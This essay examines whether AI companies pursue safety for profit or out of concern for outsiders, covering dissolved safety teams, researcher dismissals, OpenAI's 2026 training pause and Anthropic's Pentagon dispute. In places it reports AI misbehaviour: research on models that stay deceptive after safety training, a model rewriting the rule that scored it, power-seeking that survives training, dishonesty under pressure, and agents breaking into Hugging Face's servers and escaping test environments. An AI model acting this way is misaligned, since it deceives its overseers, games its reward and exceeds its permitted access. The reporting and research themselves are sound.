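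Later studies support the distinction between capability and safety. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) put models in situations where a false answer would be useful, such as writing a press statement, then asked them neutral questions to establish what they believed. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a correlation of 87.3%) but to be less honest under pressure (−59.9%). The individual scores are now out of date, and *Lies We Can See* (2026) reports high scores on the same test for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. If scale alone doesn't make models honest, OpenAI probably did something else to improve them, though it could have done so for its customers or for society.

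Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models that companies released in 2024 and 2025. Models that scored higher on knowledge tests also tended to do better at retail tasks (a correlation of 60%) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−44%). In a larger sample of 40 models, the second correlation shrank to −16%, so knowledge seems to have no consistent connection with this kind of safety.

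The developer seemed to matter more. Models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on which organisation had made them. This suggests companies have real choices about safety even when they compete in the same market. However, the sample included only a few models from most developers, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that the developers' choices caused the differences.

They also found that a company could choose a test that favored its own model, because three benchmarks ranked the same 18 models in different orders. On another commonly used measure, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of 21 real models.

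### Research with no evident product use

Some company papers are hard to explain as product improvement. Delaney and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and others, mostly at Anthropic, trained language models to be deceptive and then gave them safety training. The models generally stayed deceptive. In another Anthropic experiment, a model tried to rewrite the rule that scored its behaviour. At Google DeepMind, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár found that a tendency to seek power could survive an AI system's training. OpenAI researchers used a weak model to supervise a much stronger one, to imitate a future in which people must supervise AI more capable than themselves.

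Delaney and colleagues judge that building models that misbehave goes against a company's usual incentives. It could alarm the public, give lawmakers evidence for new rules, and make the company easier to sue, since the company would have known about the danger. It also gives customers nothing they can use soon. These few papers are therefore better evidence of motive than the 31 on human feedback. They fit best with the view that some researchers, and the leaders who let them publish, want to understand the danger whether or not the work is profitable.

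Such papers are also consistent with a commercial motive, since they may help a company hire researchers and control the more capable models it expects to sell later. Publishing a paper also costs little compared with delaying a model for six months, so Anthropic's willingness to publish one doesn't show how much profit it would give up. The three-company count also found few of these papers, with one on model organisms and three on power-seeking.

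### Secrecy, taste and overlap

Paper counts cover only the research that companies publish. Suppose a company completes 50 projects on robustness and 50 on interpretability, but publishes only 10 of the robustness projects and 40 of the interpretability ones. An outsider would count four interpretability papers for every one on robustness, although the company did equal amounts of both. Delaney and colleagues think robustness research is especially likely to stay secret because attackers could learn from it, while interpretability research is relatively harmless to publish.

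Companies also have a reason to hide methods that make a model both safer and more useful, since rivals could copy them. This might explain why so few papers were about honesty. If so, companies are more commercial than their published papers suggest.

Secrecy can also hide unfavorable findings. Strauss and colleagues point out that a company's records may reveal bias or manipulation and expose it to lawsuits. When a company publishes nothing about addiction to its chatbots, outsiders can't tell whether it never studied the problem or withheld what it found.

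The problem may be getting worse. Strauss and colleagues found that several institutions published fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023. The fall was particularly steep at Google DeepMind, and they cite a Financial Times report that DeepMind was slowing the release of research to keep its competitive edge.

Researchers' preferences probably explain part of the pattern too. Silva found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements and only about 1% studied people. Experiments that a computer can score overnight suit ambitious researchers at both universities and companies. A study of whether teenagers become dependent on a chatbot would require recruiting them, getting their parents' consent and following them for months.

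Fear of catastrophe also shapes what researchers want to study. Strauss and colleagues attribute companies' focus on models rather than products partly to commerce and partly to a philosophy that emphasises unlikely but catastrophic dangers. They regard that philosophy as a distortion, but if they are right about its influence, profit isn't the whole explanation, because people who fear a catastrophe would study alignment even if it weren't profitable.

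The overlap between safety research and business value is the hardest explanation to separate from the others. Training on human feedback, for example, began as safety research but also helped customers, so either motive could explain why companies work on it. The most popular topic in the three-company count is therefore the least informative about motive.

Better data could help to decide between these explanations. Records of staff time and computing budgets, including those for unpublished projects, would show how far secrecy distorts the counts. A list of proposals that managers rejected would help separate researchers' tastes from the company's incentives. If researchers had often asked to study addiction and managers had always refused, taste would be a poor explanation for the lack of papers on it. Comparing researchers' work before and after they change jobs would also help. Someone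 who studied bias at Stanford and switched to alignment at Google may have done so because of her new employer, although her interests could also have changed before she moved.

When research on a topic could serve both profit and resilience, we would need cases in which the topic's commercial value changed suddenly to tell the motives apart. Suppose a government drops a planned rule that would have required companies to explain their models' decisions, which makes interpretability less valuable to them. If a company then halves its interpretability team while the rest of its research grows, it was probably doing much of that work because it expected the rule. If the team is still the same size three years later, profit becomes a less likely explanation.

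## What happens to safety and ethics teams when they stand in the way

Published papers show which problems company researchers study, but not what happens when their findings would delay a launch. Since 2020, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI have all broken up or reorganised teams whose job included raising objections. The companies usually say they are spreading the work more widely, while former members often say they lost influence, and both accounts can be true of the same change.

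### Teams broken up since 2020

| Date | Team | What the company did | Where the staff went |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 to February 2021 | Google, Ethical AI | Parted with both of its leaders | The others joined a new responsible AI group |
| September 2022 | Meta, Responsible Innovation | Disbanded it | Most expected similar work elsewhere in Meta |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | Microsoft, ethics and society | Shrank it to about seven people, then closed it | Most moved to product teams; the last seven lost their jobs |
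| November 2023 | Meta, Responsible AI | Broke it up | Most joined the generative AI product group |
| May 2024 | OpenAI, Superalignment | Dissolved it | Other research teams |
| October 2024 | OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Dissolved it | Other teams |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Dissolved it | Other teams |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, safety systems | Put it under one leader with research | They stayed, with a new boss |

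Among these cases, only Microsoft dismissed everyone left in a team. At the other companies most people kept a job, so headlines that a company has "axed" its ethics team are often exaggerated. It is harder to tell whether those people could still delay a launch in their new roles.

Suppose a reviewer finds that a new chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines. If she works on a team separate from the product group, her manager's job is to report such findings, and he can take hers to an executive who outranks the product's managers. If she works in the product group, her manager may be the person who promised to launch in March, but she will probably hear about the chatbot months earlier and can suggest a fix while it is still easy to make.

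Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, left in December 2020 after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or take her name off it. Gebru says Google fired her. Google said it had accepted her resignation, and that the paper ignored relevant research. Two months later, Google dismissed Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company.

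Microsoft's case has the clearest link to competition. In 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that, after the first cut to the ethics and society team, a vice-president told the team that senior executives were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft replied that it still had its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules, and had put more people on responsible AI work in its product teams.

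Some of an ethics team's work directly conflicts with what makes a product popular. *硅谷大厂又不需要伦理学家了* (波波夫, 2026), a commentary from the research institute of the Chinese company Tencent, describes how Chloé Bakalar joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2019 on condition that she could work alongside its engineers. By 2021 she had led the development of an ethics checklist for product managers and programmers. Meta never published it, but the commentary gives a hypothetical example of what it might have covered. A man who has just lost his job tells a chatbot that it alone understands him, and asks if it will love him forever. A chatbot that says yes may keep him talking for hours, while one that passed the ethics check would tell him it has no feelings and suggest that he also talk to friends or family.

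The commentary claims that Meta's break-up of the Responsible AI team in 2023 turned ethics review into a rubber stamp and drove Bakalar to OpenAI. The dates don't fit the second claim well. According to the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*, she stayed at Meta for six years and joined OpenAI in August 2025, nearly two years after the break-up.

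### OpenAI's Superalignment team and its computing power

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. According to Fortune (2024), the company pledged 20% of its existing computing resources to this work.

The word "existing" matters a great deal. OpenAI's announcement promised a fifth of the computing power it had "secured to date", over the next four years. Suppose the company could do 100 units of computing in the first year and its capacity then doubled every year, for a total of 1,500 units over the four years. (These figures are invented.) The pledge could then mean very different amounts:

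| What the 20% refers to | Team's total over four years | Share of all computing |
|---|---|---|
| The company's whole capacity, as it grows | 300 | 20% |
| The capacity it had at the start, in every year | 80 | 5.3% |
| One year's computing at the starting level, spread over four years | 20 | 1.3% |

Most people who heard "20%" probably had the top row in mind, but the wording fits the other two better.

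In May 2024 Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more processors. Its sources, about half a dozen people familiar with the team, said that the team's allocation never came close to 20% and that the company hadn't made clear how it would calculate that figure. Leike had already said publicly that his team sometimes struggled to get computing power. The team may have been too small to use a fifth of the company's processors, which could innocently explain a low allocation but not why OpenAI would refuse requests for more.

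Sutskever and Leike both left that month, less than a year after the announcement. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI dissolved the team and said it would integrate the work more deeply into its other research. Altman replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

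Sutskever might have left even if the team had gotten all the processors it wanted, because he had voted to remove Altman in November 2023 and Altman was back within days. Leike's complaint is better evidence about the company's priorities, because it was about the safety research itself and he went on to do similar work at Anthropic.

The pledge required little of OpenAI at first and could help it recruit, but keeping it meant taking processors away from products and new models every week. Altman had said he was willing to burn billions of dollars a year in pursuit of AGI, but he still had to keep raising the money. A company that cared only about profit might well have made the same promise and then failed to keep it. Leaders who cared about safety might have done the same if they thought, each time a request came in, that they couldn't spare the processors that week.

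Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that it "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI", according to Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo*. In August he told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety were still there. He didn't think they had coordinated their departures: "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up." These figures are a critic's estimate and depend on whom he counted as working on AGI safety.

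Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on whether it and the world were ready for AGI, left in October 2024, and OpenAI disbanded his AGI Readiness team at the same time. According to Fortune (2024), he said that OpenAI had placed increasingly tight limits on what he could publish, which is one more reason to be careful with counts of company papers. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, but added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

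### Departures in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, created in 2024 to promote the company's stated aim of making AGI benefit everyone. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the seven members moved to other teams and their leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026) quotes Achiam as saying the new role would serve the same aim. He left about five months later.

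*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly in the same month. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to City AM's *Should we be worried that AI's referees are leaving the pitch?*. City AM notes that departing safety researchers haven't always given ethics as their only reason. In this remark, Sharma doesn't name a decision he thought was wrong, so we can't tell whether he meant commercial pressure or something more personal. His remark does suggest that the difficulty isn't confined to OpenAI.

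OpenAI lost more safety leaders that summer. Gizmodo reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving four days after Achiam resigned. His departure followed a reorganisation that put safety and research under one leader, Mia Glaese, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Sandhini Agarwal also left in July. She had chaired the committee that OpenAI put in charge of all its safety governance in 2025.

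The new structure could have helped or harmed safety work. Glaese was already head of alignment, according to ThePrint's *OpenAI safety chief Johannes Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle* (2026), so OpenAI gave its safety teams to someone who already worked on safety. Someone in charge of both research and safety can tell researchers to stop and fix a problem without having to persuade another department. But she is also responsible when research is late, and she no longer has a head of safety of equal rank to argue with her.

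Bakalar left in July too, without an announcement. A person familiar with her role told the Financial Times that she had been OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist and that the company had no replacement. OpenAI's spokesperson said that ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team" there, and that several research teams build it into the models. Bakalar declined to comment, but she had recently told a conference that ethics was everyone's responsibility and that no AI developer should rely on one person as its "moral centre".

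She presumably didn't mean that a company needs no ethicist. If everyone is responsible, each person can assume somebody else has checked, as with the clinic, insurer and doctor in Critch's example of the unexpected medical bill. Still, one ethicist can't have reviewed much of what a company as large as OpenAI builds, so her departure probably changed its products less than the headlines suggested.

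Commercial executives were leaving at the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Altman's deputy, the chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer among those who left within about a month, as OpenAI prepared to go public. One of its sources called the departures a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. The turnover was therefore at least partly a purge of management, which a count of safety staff alone would miss.

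OpenAI named a new revenue chief from outside as the old one left, but it gave Heidecke's job to an interim head, Saachi Jain, while it looked for someone permanent, and it left Bakalar's job empty. This is roughly what the commercial view predicts, although three jobs are very few and a good head of safety may simply be harder to find. Axios also cites a Wired report that the teams aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation when those models turned out to have escaped their test environments. Even so, the company said in early August that it would slow work on its next model to strengthen security.

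### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety and alignment: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They wrote to the company's safety oversight bodies and then published the letter. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, which the three dispute, saying they did their jobs as the company understood those jobs at the time.

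The dispute goes back to July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine its internal records of the attack. Korbak was their technical contact. He says OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done or when, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

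*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, describes an unprecedented investigation in which OpenAI was still writing the rules as the work went on. If so, Korbak could have broken a rule that didn't exist when he started, or that nobody had told him about.

Balesni was working with other companies on *monitorability*, people's ability to follow what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. He wanted AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Such an agreement could put a company at a disadvantage, because a less readable design might be faster or more capable. The letter says that Balesni consulted board members and senior executives, told his managers what he was doing and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He says the company told him that he talked too much to outside safety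 organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

Wang's case is different. She had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. By her account, she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. Her messages and the executive's appeared in one inbox, and she accidentally opened a sensitive one. She says she told the executive within minutes.

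CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies. OpenAI told ABC News that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but didn't say exactly what the three had done (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader said the company strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations.

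Those recommendations were to let outside auditors work inside the company, as Altman had promised on 12 September, to keep models monitorable, and to let safety staff talk openly with outside experts. Korbak and colleagues feared OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut METR off. OpenAI said it remained committed to outside evaluators.

Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without spreading the same sensitive information, and the three have an obvious interest in a favourable account. But they also say that rumours accuse them of sharing a memo meant for the board, and that nobody at OpenAI ever asked them about this. If that allegation was part of the case, a thorough investigation should have done so. All three may also have broken rules that the company would have let someone less troublesome break. Google also cited the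 mishandling of confidential material when it dismissed Mitchell in 2021, and outsiders couldn't tell who was right in that case either.

Publicly voicing concern about the pace of AI probably wasn't enough to get someone fired, since 394 OpenAI employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, according to the letter. If the company did punish these three over their views, it was probably for acting on those views with people outside the company.

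The dismissals could make other employees more cautious even if they were justified. Suppose a researcher will lose $2 million in shares if she leaves this year. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that she will lose her job for raising a concern, her expected loss from speaking up is $20,000. Then three colleagues who worked closely with outside safety groups lose their jobs, and she doesn't know which rule they broke. If she now puts the chance at 10%, her expected loss is $200,000. OpenAI could reduce that loss by saying precisely what staff may share and with whom, as requested in the letter.

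### What the work is like inside a company

Most of what people know about daily life in these teams comes from interviews. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI in industry. The interviewees described companies that mostly reacted to outside pressure, such as bad press, and rarely looked for problems beforehand. Many did the work on top of their ordinary jobs. Their performance reviews rewarded other things, and it was often unclear who would be held responsible for harm.

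Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed people whose job was to bring ethics into technology products. They found that these workers struggled to get attention when everyone else was working towards a launch. Companies also set their goals in numbers, which puts ethics at a disadvantage. A product manager can report that a feature raised daily use by 3%, but an ethics worker who talks him out of a harmful feature can't count the harm she prevented.

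Ali and colleagues' interviewees also said that frequent reorganisations cut them off from the colleagues and knowledge they relied on. This weakens the companies' usual defence that the work continues elsewhere. Someone who spent a year learning which engineer to ask about the training data and gaining his cooperation has to start again after a reorganisation, even if her salary and job title stay the same. OpenAI rearranged its safety work five times in a little over two years, in May 2024, October 2024, spring 2025, February 2026 and July 2026.

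As a result, according to Ali and colleagues, individuals take a personal risk when they raise a problem, and the risk is greater for people from marginalised groups. Both sets of interviews predate most of the race to build AGI, and people who agree to be interviewed about ethics at work may be more frustrated than their colleagues. But the two teams heard similar complaints, and promoting people for what they launch is enough to produce such complaints, even without hostile leaders.

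An October 2026 survey seems to show silence on a much larger scale. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and that 54% had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry, and 40% feared losing shares or the right to future ones. The survey comes from Movchan Agency, which published it on its own blog.

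The 82% figure is weaker evidence about safety than it seems. The question covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", so an engineer who let a colleague exaggerate a product's speed in a sales presentation counts the same as one who hid a dangerous flaw. A single occasion in a whole career also puts someone among the 82%, and "AI workers" could include many people who have never worked on a leading model.

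Employees elsewhere keep quiet about as often. When Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees from various industries for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, 85% said that they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. So the 82% may mostly reflect how employees behave in any industry. The fear of losing shares is more specific to this one, where the shares earned over a few years can be worth more than a house. A company's success can therefore make its staff quieter, because the shares they would lose keep rising in value.

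### The teams that grew and the people who stayed

Some companies were adding safety staff while others lost them. In May 2023, two months after closing its ethics and society team, Microsoft said that nearly 350 of its employees worked on responsible AI. Only about a third did so full time, and a lawyer who spends one afternoon a week on it can't replace a full-time designer. Even so, the larger group may catch more problems than the seven people Microsoft had dismissed.

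Google DeepMind is a stronger example. Its AGI safety and alignment team said in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% the previous year and by another 37% so far that year, or about 90% in total. The same month, Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI had lost nearly half of its AGI safety staff.

People who leave angry also get much more attention. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers and 15 leave in a year, which would be unremarkable in a business where rivals keep offering people more money. If three of the 15 publish a complaint, newspapers will run three stories about a safety team in trouble and none about the 85 researchers who stayed. Some departures don't fit that story. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela gave up running OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, to become an intern on one of its health care teams because he missed writing code.

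Researchers may resign for reasons other than their employer's conduct. NPR reports that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents contributed to a researcher's decision to resign from Anthropic. The researcher then warned lawmakers and the public about where the technology was heading.

But the silence of the people who stayed is weak evidence of approval. They have shares to lose, and some may think they can do more good by arguing in private. Kokotajlo, Leike and Brundage had worked on the problem inside OpenAI and gave specific reasons for leaving, so their accounts deserve more weight than their number, three out of 100, would suggest.

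The contrast between OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2024 is hard to explain by competition alone, since they were competing with each other. Google could fund safety researchers from its search advertising profits, while OpenAI depended on investors. This may explain some of the difference, and the choices of the companies' leaders probably explain some too. Still, hiring researchers costs a company much less than letting them delay a model, and a team can double in size without ever stopping a launch.

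## Decisions in which safety cost a company time or money

In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped training some of its newest models while it repaired their safeguards, a more costly step than hiring safety researchers. This pause and three other decisions from 2026 each had a visible cost, but the company making the decision also had something to gain.

### OpenAI's pause in training

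Two events led to the pause. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) said the company couldn't rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the top level of hacking ability in its safety framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident.

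OpenAI gave the details in two later posts, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026):

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long |
|---|---|
| Research runs in which its leading models could execute code or reach the internet | From just after the July incident; OpenAI reviewed each one before restarting it |
| Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Two weeks |
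| Work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | From 7 August; much of it was still on hold on 18 August |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Still on hold on 1 September |

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were now good enough for release. It launched the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. Willison (2026) reports in *GPT‑6 Astra* that OpenAI first released it to a limited set of organisations and planned to offer it to all paying ChatGPT users within days. Only a small group of testers got access to its full hacking abilities.

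OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar figure. The launch came less than four weeks after the first warning, so the product was probably delayed by a matter of weeks. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted that OpenAI was already releasing models more slowly than its rivals, so even a few weeks' delay would have been uncomfortable.

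The monitoring may cost OpenAI more in the long run than the two-week pause in training. OpenAI estimates that watching its models for dangerous behaviour takes about 20% as much computing power as running them. If it has a fixed number of processors for this work, it can do only about 83% (100/120) as much on the affected runs for as long as it keeps the monitoring.

OpenAI said it had paused model work because its safeguards had to stay ahead of its models' abilities. Altman said on 7 August that the company needed "a little longer to do this safely" but "hopefully not too long", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

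Albergotti (2026) gives the best commercial explanation in *OpenAI needs to hit pause*: "Safety is the product." OpenAI's test results support him because they describe a product that is easier to sell, though the figures are the company's own. In a simulation based on the July incident, the previous model tried to break into off-limits systems in 56% of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never tried. Astra also refused 91.5% of disguised requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for the older model.

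OpenAI had other commercial reasons to pause. It was preparing to go public, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company saw sales to cyber defenders as a critical source of revenue. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). He also believed the company was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models.

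Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that OpenAI's framework also called for these steps. Carrying on would therefore have been embarrassing, but it was still possible. OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the time, and it could have run more tests before admitting that Astra might have crossed the risk threshold. It acted while still unsure, as one would hope leaders who cared about the danger would do.

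But OpenAI acted late. Constantin counts at least three escapes from test environments by OpenAI's agents in the three weeks before the August announcement. OpenAI concluded in its report on the Hugging Face incident that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A company that stops after the whole industry has heard about its mistake may be responding mainly to the embarrassment. As an invented example, a profit-seeking company might pause after such an incident 7 times in 10, and one that also cared about outsiders 9 times in 10. A pause would then multiply the odds that the company cares about outsiders by only about 1.3.

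OpenAI made a smaller but perhaps more revealing decision when it moved its safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first, while many other research jobs waited. In 2024, by contrast, its Superalignment team had complained of struggling to get processors. Moving safety research first brought OpenAI little publicity and delayed work on more capable models. But the choice also had a commercial use, because the company needed results from that research before it could restart its biggest run.

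The pause also bears on the claim that no company will slow down alone. On 14 August, Anthropic said that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. When OpenAI announced its pause four days later, it therefore couldn't count on its main rival to wait. Around the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, after its own agents caused incidents. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, suggests that the two companies were now competing to look more attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers.

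Pauses of a few weeks are about the longest that would fit the weaker version of the competition view. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions. He also thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. If he is right, the companies accepted a delay without getting all the safety it could have provided.

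### Anthropic's refusal of two military uses

Anthropic risked much more in its dispute with the Pentagon. Its $200 million contract barred the military from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, although it otherwise wanted the military as a customer.

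On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company a supply-chain risk to national security, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The Pentagon formally applied that label on 5 March. The label could force military contractors to stop using Claude in their Pentagon work, and the government had never before used it against a Silicon Valley company. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the same day as the ban, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Pentagon Sanctions Expose Enterprise AI’s Emerging Vendor Risks*.

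Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He argued that today's models aren't reliable enough to control weapons on their own, and that mass surveillance of Americans is incompatible with democratic values. A general might agree with the first argument, since an army doesn't want weapons that pick the wrong target. The limit on surveillance protects people who aren't party to the contract and might never learn that Claude had been reading their messages, so it is the better test of whether Anthropic would give up revenue to protect outsiders.

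#### What the refusal did to sales

Anthropic's executives said that the label put hundreds of millions of dollars of that year's revenue at risk, and possibly billions if contractors cut ties. *Anthropic Claims Pentagon Feud Could Cost It Billions* lists some of the damage they described, including a paused $15 million deal and two financial firms that held up deals worth a combined $80 million. Anthropic was suing the government at the time and had a reason to make its losses sound large, but its executives did point to specific deals.

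Overall, however, demand for Anthropic's products grew. In the week after the ban, Claude passed ChatGPT in American phone downloads for the first time, according to data from the research firm Sensor Tower reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In mid-March, Axios' *Tech companies aren't slowing relationships with Anthropic* (2026) cited data from Ramp, which handles payments for businesses, showing a surge in the share of new business buyers who chose Anthropic over OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue from businesses was also still growing.

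The Daily Perspective's *Anthropic's Pentagon clash bolsters Claude's business dominance* (2026) reports that Claude's business subscriptions on Ramp grew by 4.9% in February, while OpenAI's fell by 1.5%. The ban can't have caused much of that widely quoted growth, because it came on the second-last day of the month. Nearly one in four businesses on Ramp were already paying for Claude, up from one in 25 a year earlier. Anthropic was growing so fast that its sales could have kept rising even if it had lost a good deal of business over the dispute.

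#### Two courts and two explanations

Anthropic sued, and in March federal judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked both the label and the wider ban (CBS News, *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*). In August she ruled largely for the company, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and hadn't given it a proper chance to respond. MeriTalk notes that the August ruling doesn't require the Pentagon to use Claude. The ruling also covered eight other agencies that had stopped using Anthropic's products.

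On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result in a separate case about the Pentagon's use of a 2018 law on the security of government technology. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three judges upheld Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. They noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. The third judge dissented. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court hadn't decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case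 Next?*, predicted that it probably would.

The courts disagree about why the government acted, which affects what we can learn from the case about Anthropic. The appeals court held that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a contract term. If so, the loss came from keeping the safeguard, and Anthropic could have avoided it only by giving the safeguard up. If Lin is right that the government was punishing Anthropic's speech, a quieter refusal might have cost the company much less. Part of the loss would then have resulted from publicity, which also has commercial uses.

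#### How good a deal it was

Defence officials believed that Amodei wrote his blog post to impress Anthropic's employees and sympathetic engineers at rival companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). That is a plausible commercial motive. Employees of OpenAI and Google later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, so the stand did win sympathy among people Anthropic might want to hire.

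Whether the refusal looked profitable beforehand depends on how likely an exodus of customers seemed. In an invented example, refusing loses $100 million in profit from the contract, earns goodwill among staff and customers worth $500 million, and risks an exodus that would cost $3 billion. The refusal is then profitable only if the chance of an exodus is below about 13%. Anthropic's leaders might have thought it was that low in January, but they can hardly have thought so in early March, after the president had told the whole government to stop using their product.

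That week is the most informative part of the case because nobody could yet know that business sales would hold up. The president had already acted, but the formal label hadn't arrived. Anthropic could still have accepted the Pentagon's terms, but it promised to go to court instead. By mid-March, good early sales figures had made holding out easier. Even so, the company told investors in October that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

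This is much better evidence of a motive beyond profit than OpenAI's pause. A company that cared only about money would probably have looked for wording that let both sides claim victory. The evidence isn't conclusive, since Amodei may have feared losing his researchers more than losing the Pentagon. Even then, the researchers' concern for outsiders would have affected the company's decision.

The case also counts against the strong form of the competition view. Anthropic refused even though it was competing with OpenAI for many of the same customers, and OpenAI gained the Pentagon's business on the day Anthropic lost it. But competition limited what the refusal achieved, because the Pentagon could turn to another supplier within hours.

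### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, while its dispute with the Pentagon was in the courts, Anthropic announced that it wouldn't put its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale. It said it feared the model was too good at hacking. Instead, it offered the model to a selected group of technology and cybersecurity companies through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could find and repair flaws in their software before criminals had a similarly powerful tool.

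Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the first AI company to launch a new model this way. OpenAI set a partial precedent in 2019 when it held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for about nine months because it feared misuse. Many researchers thought this fear was exaggerated and accused OpenAI of seeking publicity.

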